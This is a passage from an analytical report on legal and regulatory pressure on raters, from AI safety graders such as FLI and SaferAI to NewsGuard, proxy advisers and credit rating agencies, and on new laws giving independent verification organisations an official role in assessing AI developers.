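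Insurance matters a great deal to a small rater because a lawsuit can cost far more than its income. The Florida hospitals want $10.5 million in legal fees from Leapfrog, which is at least 140 times what the Midas Project took in during the year before the subpoenas (less than $75,000). A policy that covers legal defence spreads the risk across many customers, so each pays a modest premium. An uninsured rater has much more to fear from a rich company's threatening letter, and may soften a true statement because it cannot afford to prove it.

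Johnston's account is the only evidence for the refusals, and nothing suggests that OpenAI asked insurers to reject him. Insurers probably refused on their own, because they try to avoid customers who are likely to make expensive claims. A group caught up in a legal fight between OpenAI and one of the world's richest people looks like such a customer, even if it has done nothing wrong. The harm can outlast the lawsuit, because an insurer may ask about past legal disputes for years.

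Different legal rules apply when a government pressures insurers. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' group, accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the claim could go ahead, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. An appeals court later gave the regulator immunity from damages, so the NRA got no money from her.

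### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard would like to rely on the same principle. It rates news websites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether they correct their errors and say who owns them. Unlike a credit rating agency, it does not charge the sites it rates. Advertisers and others pay to use the ratings, often to keep their advertisements off unreliable sites. A low score can therefore cost a publisher money, and several conservative publishers and politicians accuse NewsGuard of bias against the right.

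In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, demanded a very wide range of documents from NewsGuard. Its official reason was that advertisers and the groups advising them might have broken competition law by agreeing to boycott publishers for their politics. Competition law could reasonably apply if rival advertisers agreed not to deal with certain sites, but it is much less clear why it should apply to a company that sells each advertiser its opinion of those sites.

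The FTC then targeted NewsGuard's customers. The advertising group Omnicom needed FTC approval to buy a competitor, Interpublic. In September 2025 the FTC made that approval conditional on Omnicom not steering its clients' advertising according to publishers' political views or outside ratings of their journalistic standards. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster that NewsGuard had scored very low, had asked for stricter terms. NewsGuard had no hearing of its own before it lost the chance to sell to the world's largest advertising group.

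NewsGuard responds that it applies the same criteria to left-wing and right-wing sites, that its ratings are protected speech, and that the FTC is punishing it for opinions the government dislikes. It sued the FTC in federal court in Washington in February 2026, asking the judge to stop the document demand and the condition on Omnicom.

Media Matters, the critic that X had sued over its advertising report, had already won a preliminary ruling in a similar dispute. The FTC had sent it a demand in the same month as NewsGuard's, and in August 2025 a judge in Washington blocked the demand because it was probably retaliation for Media Matters' reporting. The ruling gives NewsGuard a helpful precedent on the document demand. The Omnicom condition is harder to challenge, since Omnicom accepted it and NewsGuard was not a party to the deal.

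### Texas, Washington and the proxy advisers

Proxy advisers recommend how shareholders should vote at company meetings, for instance on directors, executive pay or climate policy. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have most of the American market. Their clients are mainly investment funds, which hold shares in thousands of companies and can't study every vote. Company managers dislike losing votes because of the firms' advice, and Republican politicians object that the advice promotes environmental and social causes.

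In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 2337, a law on proxy advisers. If an adviser's recommendation takes account of anything other than shareholders' financial interest, such as environmental or diversity goals, the adviser must say conspicuously that its advice is not solely in shareholders' financial interest, and explain why. The state argues that investors deserve to know when advice about their money is based on other factors. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing that the law forced them to disparage their own work and penalised some viewpoints but not others. They also pointed out that some clients ask for advice that reflects social or religious values.

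On 29 August 2025 a federal judge in Austin stopped Texas from enforcing the law against the two firms until a trial. Florida's attorney general sued both firms under consumer protection and competition law that November, a year before the state sued Leapfrog.

The federal government joined in on 11 December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that described the two firms as foreign-owned and politically motivated and said they controlled more than 90 per cent of the market. ISS belongs mostly to Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, and Glass Lewis has Canadian owners. The order told the SEC to consider revising or withdrawing its rules on proxy advice, and the FTC to look into possible breaches of competition law. It does not itself ban or fine anyone, but it sets several agencies to work at once, and a win against Texas does not protect the firms from any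 of them.

Some of the official concerns are legitimate. Two firms hold most of the market, which deserves the attention of competition authorities, and ISS has a conflict of interest because it sells governance advice to companies whose shareholder votes it advises on. But the Texas law applied to the content of the advice, which suggests that conflicts of interest were not its main target.

Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing its standard voting recommendations by 2027 and help clients vote according to their own policies. It said it was responding to what clients wanted. Political pressure probably made the decision easier, because politicians have much less to attack when an adviser has no single house view. If AI raters did the same, they would give readers the evidence and let each reader choose how to weight it, and journalists would have no common grade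 to report.

### AI raters so far

No government seems to have taken similar action against an AI safety rater in 2026, at least in public. AI ratings may not yet hurt developers enough for anyone to ask officials for help. NewsGuard's scores influenced where advertisers spent money, and proxy advice influenced how shareholders voted, but a C+ from FLI has no comparable effect.

FLI would be an easier target than SaferAI if that changed. Politicians accused NewsGuard and the proxy advisers of presenting political opinions as neutral assessments, and FLI both grades companies and spends millions campaigning to regulate them. A law like the Texas one could require FLI to print a warning above its grades. FLI could weaken the case for such a law by voluntarily describing its campaigns beside its grades, including its part in the superintelligence statement that it scores companies on. SaferAI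 publishes the reason for every score and is based in France, so American officials would have less to complain about and less power over it.

Raters have so far stayed out of the largest lawsuit against developers. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or releasing new models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Neither FLI nor SaferAI is a plaintiff. Swenson reports that the complaint relies on cyberattacks and other harmful acts by AI systems, and on the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. She mentions no safety ratings, though the full complaint may cite some. The plaintiffs also accuse the companies of knowingly creating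 catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026).

The suit could still affect raters. The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. California's highest court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, but the claim makes the plaintiffs' budgets relevant, which gives the developers a good reason to ask for their accounts. The developers could also subpoena outside groups that helped with the complaint or supplied evidence for it. FLI's gradings would be useful to the plaintiffs, and a rater that volunteered such evidence might be subpoenaed, as Encode was in 2025.

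### Who can afford it

Encode had three staff in 2025, and Calvin estimated that free legal help saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A hypothetical $20,000 bill for answering a subpoena would be more than a quarter of the Midas Project's annual income, but about 0.04 per cent of the $46.2 million that FLI spent in 2025.

| Organisation | Size | Pressure | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
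| Midas Project | 1 employee; income under $75,000 | Subpoenas to the group and its founder | Legal help; refusals from every insurer it approached |
| Encode | 3 employees | Subpoenas to the group and its lawyer | Donated legal work worth thousands or tens of thousands of dollars |
| FLI | $46.2 million spent in 2025, more than half of it on grants | Subpoenas to the group and its president | Not public, but probably small beside its budget |
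| NewsGuard | Private company that lives on subscriptions | FTC document demand; condition on Omnicom | Legal fees and the loss of a very large potential customer |
| ISS and Glass Lewis | Most of the US market for proxy advice | Texas law, Florida suit, federal order | Legal fees in several places at once |

The burden on the smallest groups was more than financial. While Johnston dealt with OpenAI's lawyers, the Midas Project had nobody else to do its work. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. OpenAI, then the most valuable private company in the world, could send another subpoena at little expense.

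Government pressure is more dangerous than pressure from a company for a rater of any size. OpenAI's demands ended with the evidence-gathering period in one lawsuit, while an agency can keep an investigation open for years and start another if it loses. It can also put pressure on the rater's customers, as the FTC did with Omnicom. FLI and SaferAI sell nothing to advertisers or investors, so officials who wanted to hurt them would have to target their donors, tax status or legal right to publish.

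## Liability for lenient ratings and official supervision

Companies sue over ratings they think are too low, but investors who bought mortgage securities before 2008 complained that the ratings had been too high. They had trusted AAA ratings that the agencies later cut to junk. American courts had rarely made rating agencies pay for lenient ratings, and the SEC had no clear power to supervise the agencies until 2006. Both liability and supervision later increased, though less than reformers hoped.

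### Why investors usually lost

A pension fund that loses money on an AAA bond normally has no contract with the rating agency, because the issuer paid for the rating. Gass, Kim and Twiss, in *The Changing Landscape For Credit Rating Agencies*, list the lack of a contract among the agencies' traditional defences, along with the argument that a rating is an opinion protected by the First Amendment.

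The fund could still sue for fraud, but it would have to show that the agency did not believe its own rating. Negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone else relies on, is easier to prove. But New York courts allow that claim only if the two sides have a special relationship, something close to a contract. An agency that publishes a rating to the public has no such relationship with its readers. If a court also applies the actual malice test, as one did when Compuware sued Moody's, the fund would have to prove more than carelessness.

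The courts were sensibly cautious, because thousands of people may buy and sell a bond, and one careless rating could bankrupt an agency that owed them all a duty of care. But the agencies' "virtual immunity from liability," as Coffee calls it, meant that an agency tempted to inflate a grade risked little except damage to its reputation.

### Ratings for a few investors

The protection first weakened in a case about a structured investment vehicle (SIV), a company that sells notes to investors and uses the money to buy mortgage securities and other debt. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and King County in Washington State had bought notes from an SIV that later collapsed. They sued Moody's, S&P and Morgan Stanley, which had marketed the notes.

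In September 2009 a federal judge in New York, Shira Scheindlin, refused to dismiss the fraud claims. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings*, Scheindlin accepted that the First Amendment normally protects ratings because they concern the public, but found that these ratings did not qualify because they had gone only to a select group of investors. Shares in Moody's and in S&P's parent company fell the next day, according to Reuters' *Ruling* (2009).

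Headlines overstated the victory. Justia's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank et al v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2009) records that six weeks later Scheindlin dismissed all but one of the claims against the agencies. In a similar suit before the same judge, the agencies objected in their *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012) that a "select group" of thousands of institutions was hardly a group. They also cited three recent decisions in their favor, including a New York state judge's dismissal of a negligence claim by the same Abu Dhabi bank. The parties settled both suits in 2013, so no jury decided whether the agencies had committed fraud.

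The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, had more success with a negligence claim against the rating agencies. It had invested $1.3 billion in structured investment vehicles that collapsed soon afterwards, according to *California Appeals Court Hears Oral Argument in CalPERS' Rating Agency Suit* (2014), by the fund's lawyers, Berman Tabacco. The trial judge let the case proceed in 2010. Daily Journal's *Anti-SLAPP Happy* quotes the judge's view that the ratings were "an economic activity designed for a limited target" and not a matter of public concern.

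Moody's and S&P then tried to end the case under California's anti-SLAPP law, but lost in *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014). *CalPERS Allowed To Continue Rating Agency Suit* (2014) explains that the appeals court, unlike the trial judge, found that the suit arose from speech about a public issue. But the court let the suit continue because CalPERS had shown enough evidence that it would probably win at trial, as the law required. S&P settled for $125 million in 2015 and Moody's for $130 million in 2016. Together, the settlements were about a fifth of what CalPERS had invested, though it did not lose the whole investment.

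An AI rater that publishes its grades free to everyone, as FLI and SaferAI do, would probably get the older and stronger protection if a reader sued over a grade that was too generous. A firm that sold confidential safety grades to a few insurers or investors would be more exposed to liability.

### The Australian councils

Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment to protect credit ratings, and its courts went further. In 2006 S&P gave an AAA rating to a product designed by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The product used borrowed money to bet on the creditworthiness of large companies and increased the bet after losses. Councils in New South Wales, including Bathurst, invested about A$16 million in it and lost more than 90 per cent within two years.

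In 2012 the Federal Court held that no reasonably competent agency could have given the product an AAA. S&P had not calculated its own figure for market volatility, a crucial input, and had used one from the bank that was paying for the rating. That figure was much too low. The court also held that S&P owed the councils a duty of care, although they had no contract with it, because it knew that such investors would rely on the rating and could not assess the risk themselves. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2014. S&P, the bank and the adviser that had sold the product to the councils shared the liability.

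The councils won because of how S&P had produced the grade, which shows that a court can judge the quality of a rating without punishing every wrong prediction. An AI rater that copied a developer's test results into its assessment without checking them would be open to the same criticism, at least if it had promised to check.

### The government's case against S&P

In the largest case against a rating agency, the US Department of Justice sued S&P for $5 billion in February 2013 under a 1989 law against fraud that affects banks. The department argued that S&P had told investors its ratings were objective and independent while adjusting its criteria to win business.

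S&P answered that such promises were "puffery", vague boasts that no sensible investor relies on. The judge rejected this argument, unsurprisingly, since S&P could not have sold its ratings if nobody had relied on its independence. Any rater that advertises its independence takes a similar risk, as Leapfrog discovered when it told patients that its grades did not depend on its survey.

S&P also claimed that the government was retaliating against it for lowering the credit rating of the United States from AAA in August 2011. Moody's had not lowered its rating, and the government had sued only S&P. The chairman of S&P's parent company said Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had called him days after the downgrade and warned of consequences. Geithner denied making any threat.

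There is only weak evidence that the federal government sued S&P in retaliation for downgrading American debt. The investigation began before the downgrade, and Moody's, which had not downgraded the United States, paid the federal government and several states about $864 million in 2017 over its own mortgage ratings. S&P withdrew its accusation of retaliation in February 2015 as part of a $1.375 billion settlement, so the withdrawal proves little by itself.

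The suspicion would have been hard to avoid, whatever the government's motives, because outsiders can't easily tell a justified penalty from revenge when a government punishes its own rater. Few governments are graded by AI safety raters, but many buy from AI developers or want their country's developers to succeed.

### How official status protected three agencies

American regulation made it difficult for customers to discipline credit rating agencies by leaving them. Banks had needed ratings to buy bonds since 1936, and in 1975 the SEC began to use ratings to decide how much capital securities brokers must hold. According to the Mercatus Center, the SEC worried that bogus firms would sell AAA ratings to anyone who paid. To exclude them, it recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch as nationally recognized statistical rating organizations, or NRSROs.

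Over the next 25 years the SEC admitted only four more firms, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. The SEC published no criteria and did not explain its refusals. Bradshaw (2021) writes in *Credit Rating Agencies* that its most important test was whether the market already recognised a firm nationally, which was hard for newcomers to achieve because customers preferred agencies that had the official status.

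By 2005 at least 8 federal statutes, 47 federal rules and 100 state laws referred to credit ratings. So an investor who thought Moody's was incompetent might still need a Moody's rating to buy a bond. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that rating agencies sell "regulatory licenses" more than information, so they can stay profitable even if their ratings are poor.

In 2006 Congress set out how agencies could register as NRSROs and gave the SEC power to make and enforce rules. There were ten NRSROs by 2008, but opening the register did not create serious rivals to the three large agencies. They had about 95 per cent of the market at the time of the 2007 crash, and Bush gives their share of outstanding ratings in 2019 as 95.1 per cent, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

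### What the Dodd-Frank Act did

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, tried both to supervise credit rating agencies more closely and to reduce reliance on them. Coffee traces the first aim to reformers who blamed the fees issuers pay for ratings, and the second to reformers who blamed the official status of ratings and wanted to remove it.

The Act created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC to examine every NRSRO each year. Agencies had to publish their past accuracy in a common format, along with the assumptions behind their methods. Sales staff could no longer influence ratings, and if an analyst left to work for a company they had recently rated, the agency had to review the rating.

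According to the 2019 examination report, one of the larger agencies had asked its analysts to promote new products to the companies whose debt they rated. A larger agency had also taken 18 months to lower a rating it had wrongly confirmed, and did not disclose the mistake. The reports do not name the agencies responsible, and the SEC refused Partnoy's freedom of information request for the names. Investors therefore cannot use the reports to choose a more careful agency. Bush adds that the breaches in the 2015 report led to recommendations but no suspensions, although the SEC has named and penalised S&P and Moody's in separate cases.

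Congress also ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. The Mercatus Center had recommended something similar, hoping that banks would seek out advisers that proved reliable. Agencies removed most of the references, but ratings remained in use. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation now tells banks to judge for themselves whether a borrower can pay, but still lets them consult ratings. Money market funds must disclose the ratings they considered. The order did not cover state laws, and California still required a top rating for some of its own borrowing.

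A small bank has few alternatives to ratings because it cannot analyse hundreds of bonds itself, so removing a rating from the rules is evidently much harder than adding one. Coffee had predicted this difficulty for small banks, comparing "do-it-yourself" analysis of complicated debt to do-it-yourself brain surgery.

### The freeze of July 2010

The reform with the most dramatic effect, which lasted about a day, was Dodd-Frank's repeal of SEC Rule 436(g). When a company sells bonds to the public, it files a prospectus. American law makes accountants and other experts who consent to appear in it liable for false statements there, unless they can show that they investigated properly. Rule 436(g) had exempted the recognised rating agencies. After the repeal, an issuer needed an agency's consent to include its rating.

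The agencies refused to let sellers include their ratings in prospectuses. Other SEC rules required the sellers of many asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by a pool of loans, to state the ratings there. Those sellers could not legally include the ratings or leave them out, so new public sales stopped. The SEC quickly promised not to take action against sellers that omitted the ratings, and later extended the promise indefinitely. Investors kept using the ratings without the agencies taking on the liability.

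Bradshaw thinks the refusal implies that the agencies had little confidence in their own work. That is too harsh, because the sums would worry even a careful agency. At S&P's top list price in 2008, a $500 million bond brought in $212,500. If a court could make the agency cover a total loss, the fee would pay for that risk only if the chance of such a judgement was below

212,500 ÷ 500,000,000 = about 1 in 2,350,

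before the agency had paid a single analyst. Few bonds lose all their value, and agencies could have raised their prices or bought insurance. But they had threatened to withhold consent over a similar proposal in 1977, and it must have been obvious that the SEC would not let the market stay shut.

A regulator can impose liability on a rater only if it is prepared for the rater to stop rating. The SEC could not let credit raters stop because so many transactions required a rating. Nobody needs an FLI grade to sell an AI model, so a similar law would lead FLI to stop publishing grades.

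Dodd-Frank also let investors proceed with a private fraud suit against a rating agency if they alleged facts suggesting that it knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate. Bradshaw reports that few investors have sued, and argues that Congress should have allowed suits over carelessness too.

### Data for rival agencies

The SEC tried a lighter remedy in Rule 17g-5, part of which took effect in June 2010. The rule requires a bank that hires one agency to rate a structured deal to put the information it gives that agency on a password-protected website for the other NRSROs. The aim was to make unsolicited ratings of mortgage deals possible, so that a rival could expose an inflated AAA.

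Hardly any rival agencies rated deals under the rule. GlobalCapital's *Dealers should pay for credit ratings* calls it a "damp squib", since agencies had little appetite for rating complicated deals for free. The article does mention occasional public arguments over controversial deals, so the rule had some effect. The rule gave rivals access to the data, but somebody still had to pay for the analysis. Congress had also asked the SEC to consider a system that would assign agencies to deals, but the SEC never set one up.

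AI raters have the reverse problem, because donors already pay for unsolicited ratings but developers keep most of the evidence. A version of Rule 17g-5 that required developers to share with every qualified assessor whatever they give to one might work better than the original did, though developers would probably respond by giving the first assessor less.

### Europe's rules

The European Union, which had left the agencies largely alone, began to regulate them in 2009. Since 2011 its financial markets regulator, ESMA, has registered and supervised them directly. Bush considers the European rules tougher than the American ones, for several reasons:

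- An agency must rotate the analysts who work on a client, and analysts may not take a senior job with a company they rated until six months afterwards.
- Anyone with 5 per cent of one agency may not hold 5 per cent of another, and an agency may not rate a company if the same shareholder owns 10 per cent of both.
- Issuers of structured products must hire two agencies.
- An issuer of re-securitisations, which are securities made from other securities, must change agency after four years.

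The last rule addresses the underlying problem, because an agency that will lose the client anyway has less reason to please it. But the rule has had almost no effect, because it covers re-securitisation, which never recovered after the crisis and which the EU later mostly banned. The limit on shareholders does not apply between agencies in the same group. Two ratings are also a weak safeguard if each agency relaxes its standards to match the other, as Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that agencies did before 2008.

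A 2013 amendment in Europe also lets investors claim damages from an agency that breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected the rating and the investor reasonably relied on it. This is difficult to prove, especially without access to the agency's files, and national law decides many of the remaining legal questions. There is little sign that investors have used this right.

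ESMA names the agencies it penalises, which the SEC does not do in its annual reports. In 2021 ESMA fined Moody's about €3.7 million over conflicts of interest involving shareholders. The fine was less than 0.1 per cent of Moody's revenue that year, so the publicity probably mattered more.

### Whether ratings improved

The best-known study of the American reforms is *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang. It compares corporate bond ratings before and after the law and finds that the agencies gave lower ratings afterwards and more false warnings, meaning low grades for companies that did not then default. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

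The paper attributes the lower ratings to agencies protecting themselves. An agency can get into trouble when a company it rated AAA defaults, but nobody sues when a company it rated BB survives, so a worried agency lowers its ratings across the board. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect. This pattern fits the explanation, but it relies on Fitch's market share, the same measure that caused the dispute over competition.

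Ed deHaan's *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2017) is more favourable. It found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, including at predicting default, while the bond market relied on them less. Both papers could be right. If investors had stopped trusting the agencies, prices would react less to downgrades even if the downgrades were better founded than before. The rate of false warnings also depends on the economy. If 10 per cent of low-rated companies default in a recession and 2 per cent in a recovery, the share of low ratings that prove to be false warnings rises from 90 to 98 per cent even though the agencies have changed nothing. The law's effect is difficult to separate from those of the recovery and the agencies' damaged reputation, since all three came at nearly the same time.

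Both papers study corporate bonds, where ratings had not gone badly wrong, so they offer little evidence about the structured products that prompted the reforms. But AI raters could plausibly protect themselves in the way Dimitrov and colleagues describe. A rater that gave a developer an A before a catastrophe might never regain its credibility, while one that gives every developer a D or an F takes almost no risk but is little help to anyone choosing between them.

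### Could Europe's ESG rules reach an AI safety rating?

In 2024 the EU extended much of its approach to cover ESG ratings, and the rules began to apply on 2 July 2026. ESMA supervises these raters directly as well, according to its *ESG Rating Providers*. Larger providers that wanted to continue had until 2 November to apply for authorisation, according to Linklaters' *ESMA issues statement on publication or distribution of ESG ratings*.

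The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) defines an ESG rating broadly, as an opinion or score on a company's environmental, social, human rights or governance characteristics, or its impact on such matters. The rating must follow an established method and a defined ranking system. It counts whatever it is called, and whether or not the company asked for it or supplied any information. FLI grades companies from A+ to F by a published method, and one of its six domains is called "governance and accountability", so a lawyer could make a good case that its index is an ESG rating.

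The exemptions are what keep today's AI raters outside.

| Rater | Would the rules apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | No | It is a nonprofit and publishes its ratings free |
| FLI | No | It is also a nonprofit, and for a rater based outside the EU, publishing on a website does not count |
| AI Lab Watch | No | The rules are not meant for individuals who publish for non-commercial purposes |
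| Gray Swan | Probably not | It tests models, while the rules cover ratings of companies, public bodies and financial products |
| An ESG agency that adds AI safety to its governance score | Yes, if it operates in the EU | It already sells ESG ratings |
| A new firm that sells safety grades of developers to European investors | Probably | It would sell ratings of companies by subscription |

Gray Swan's position is slightly uncertain because the regulation also covers companies that a rating assesses "implicitly", and a ranking of models gives some information about the companies that built them.

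A nonprofit loses its exemption if it charges companies to be rated or to report their data, or charges readers to see the ratings. SaferAI could therefore keep publishing its 65 criteria for free, but selling investors a more detailed version might require ESMA's permission. A small European provider can start with a simpler registration, which lasts up to three years. After that it needs full authorisation, and ESMA can charge it fees and fine it.

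Some of the duties would improve AI ratings. A rater must tell a company before rating it for the first time and, on request, let the company check the data for factual errors without influencing the method or the result. The rater must disclose its methods and the limits of its information, and it may not sell consulting services from the same legal entity. Unlike the Texas law on proxy advisers, the regulation does not regulate the content of ratings.

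The rules on conflicts of interest would be harder for FLI to meet. They bar people from working on a rating if a reasonable, informed outsider would conclude that a relationship with the company, including one involving advocacy, had compromised their independence. Sneha Revanur, who graded OpenAI a year after it subpoenaed her organisation, might be excluded.

Exempt nonprofits are only expected to "endeavour" to follow the disclosure rules. They can ignore the regulation's other rules as long as their ratings are free, which gives a small European rater a reason to keep relying on grants instead of charging subscribers.

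## Laws that give private AI verifiers an official role

Europe's ESG rules do not apply to today's nonprofit AI raters. Some American legislators want to give private assessors of AI, which they call independent verification organisations (IVOs), an official role. The idea became law in Connecticut and California in 2026. A bill in Congress would go further and require the largest developers to hire an IVO.

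### How the model is supposed to work

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed making AI developers buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses, an idea known as "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy writer who likens the arrangement to bank supervision, calls his version "private governance", and a nonprofit named Fathom turned it into model legislation. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, summarises these proposals while arguing against them. In outline, they work like this:

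1. The state decides which outcomes it wants, such as a low risk that AI systems help people attack power grids.
2. It licenses private organisations that can check for those outcomes, and can withdraw the licence later.
3. A developer chooses one of these IVOs, pays it and gives it access. The IVO decides which tests to run and what counts as passing.
4. If the developer passes, it gets a legal benefit. In the strongest version, somebody who loses money in a power cut caused with the help of a certified model cannot sue its developer.

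Supporters argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies building them do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. A private verifier can change its tests every month, and competition should reward the verifiers with the best methods.

Ball also defends the legal benefit in replies to readers of the newsletter Hyperdimensional, arguing that the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent catastrophes because companies tend to ignore risks so large that they would be ruined anyway. Ball relies on the licence to keep verifiers honest. If the state revoked a verifier's licence, every company it had certified would lose its protection at once, so the verifier would have a strong reason to worry about major harms.

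### California and Connecticut

California's SB 813 began close to the strongest version of such a law. It would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later draft would have created a state commission to oversee the verifiers. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2026 and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, although Weil had written in July that it had failed.

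The enacted law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much weaker. By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO, and it grants no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a developer's audit that met the state's chosen standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An IVO may charge a market price to the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

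A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because they would add separate California rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

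Connecticut's pilot programme runs from July 2027 to June 2030 and may include at most five IVOs. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), an applicant must name the risks it will check for, define an acceptable level of each, and propose measurable targets. The state reviews these proposals and writes the agreed scope into a memorandum with each IVO. In theory the state sets the outcomes, but the verifiers draft them. This is understandable because the consumer protection department has no large staff of AI specialists, but it gives the verifiers a great deal of influence over how demanding their own test is.

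In Connecticut, a developer can use its certificate as evidence only when a private party sues it over personal injury or property damage, and only for the risk the certificate covers. It cannot use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The state can remove an IVO if a serious flaw in its methods results in a model it verified causing the type of harm the programme was meant to prevent.

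Virginia is further behind. Its General Assembly ordered the state's technology commission to study whether to create such a system, who would run it and what it would cost, with a report due in November 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues, two from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It was still pending in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Fathom (2026) praised it as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Some in the industry had objected to the audits in an earlier draft (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), but OpenAI endorsed the bill in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure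 that would require independent audits of AI models*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates two kinds of outside assessment. An annual audit would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. An IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would need an IVO.

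The IVO would get unredacted records, access to staff and systems, and a view of models that the company uses only internally. It would have to describe any limits on its access. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore could not block a finding before officials see it, a power OpenAI had under its agreement with METR. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix the problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that is enough. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of each report.

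Developers would get no protection from lawsuits in return, but the bill would protect licensed IVOs. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence.

### What existing laws ask of outside assessors

Most current rules require developers to describe their use of outside assessment but let them decide what that use will be. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to disclose how much they were involved when it releases a model. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. Josephine Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a developer can meet this requirement equally well with rigorous evaluators or box-ticking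 consultants. Schwab adds that the law rewards developers for promising little, as California's fines may also do.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign should have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator.

| Law or code | Must a developer use an outside assessor? | Legal value of the assessment |
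|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, but it must describe any use of one | No specific benefit |
| New York RAISE Act | No, but it must describe any use of one | No specific benefit |
| EU code of practice | Usually, for the riskiest models of signatories | Helps to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| California SB 813 | No | Evidence in lawsuits, but not conclusive |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Evidence in private injury and property suits |
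| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, if the developer is large enough | No shield; a bad finding can lead to a suspension |

The FRONTIER Act could override some of the state laws in this table. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about transparency, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The summary gives SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. Connecticut's pilot and SB 813 might survive because neither imposes obligations on developers.

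### The developer as the customer

The main objection to the IVO model is that developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them, as bond issuers did with the credit rating agencies before 2008. Weil expects that developers would likewise shop around and verifiers would be lenient. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, also charges manufacturers to test their products, but Weil thinks it stays rigorous because a dangerous toaster would hurt the people who buy it. AI can harm people who never bought or used it, so customers have less reason to demand a strict verifier. Weil would instead make developers carry liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing the risk would also pay for their mistakes.

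California's ban on fees that depend on the result addresses only the most obvious form of the conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act has the same ban for its annual audits, but leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations. Neither stops a developer from switching verifiers. If six developers qualified as very large and three IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its income from this work if one left. American credit rating agencies may not get 10 per cent or more of their income from any one client.

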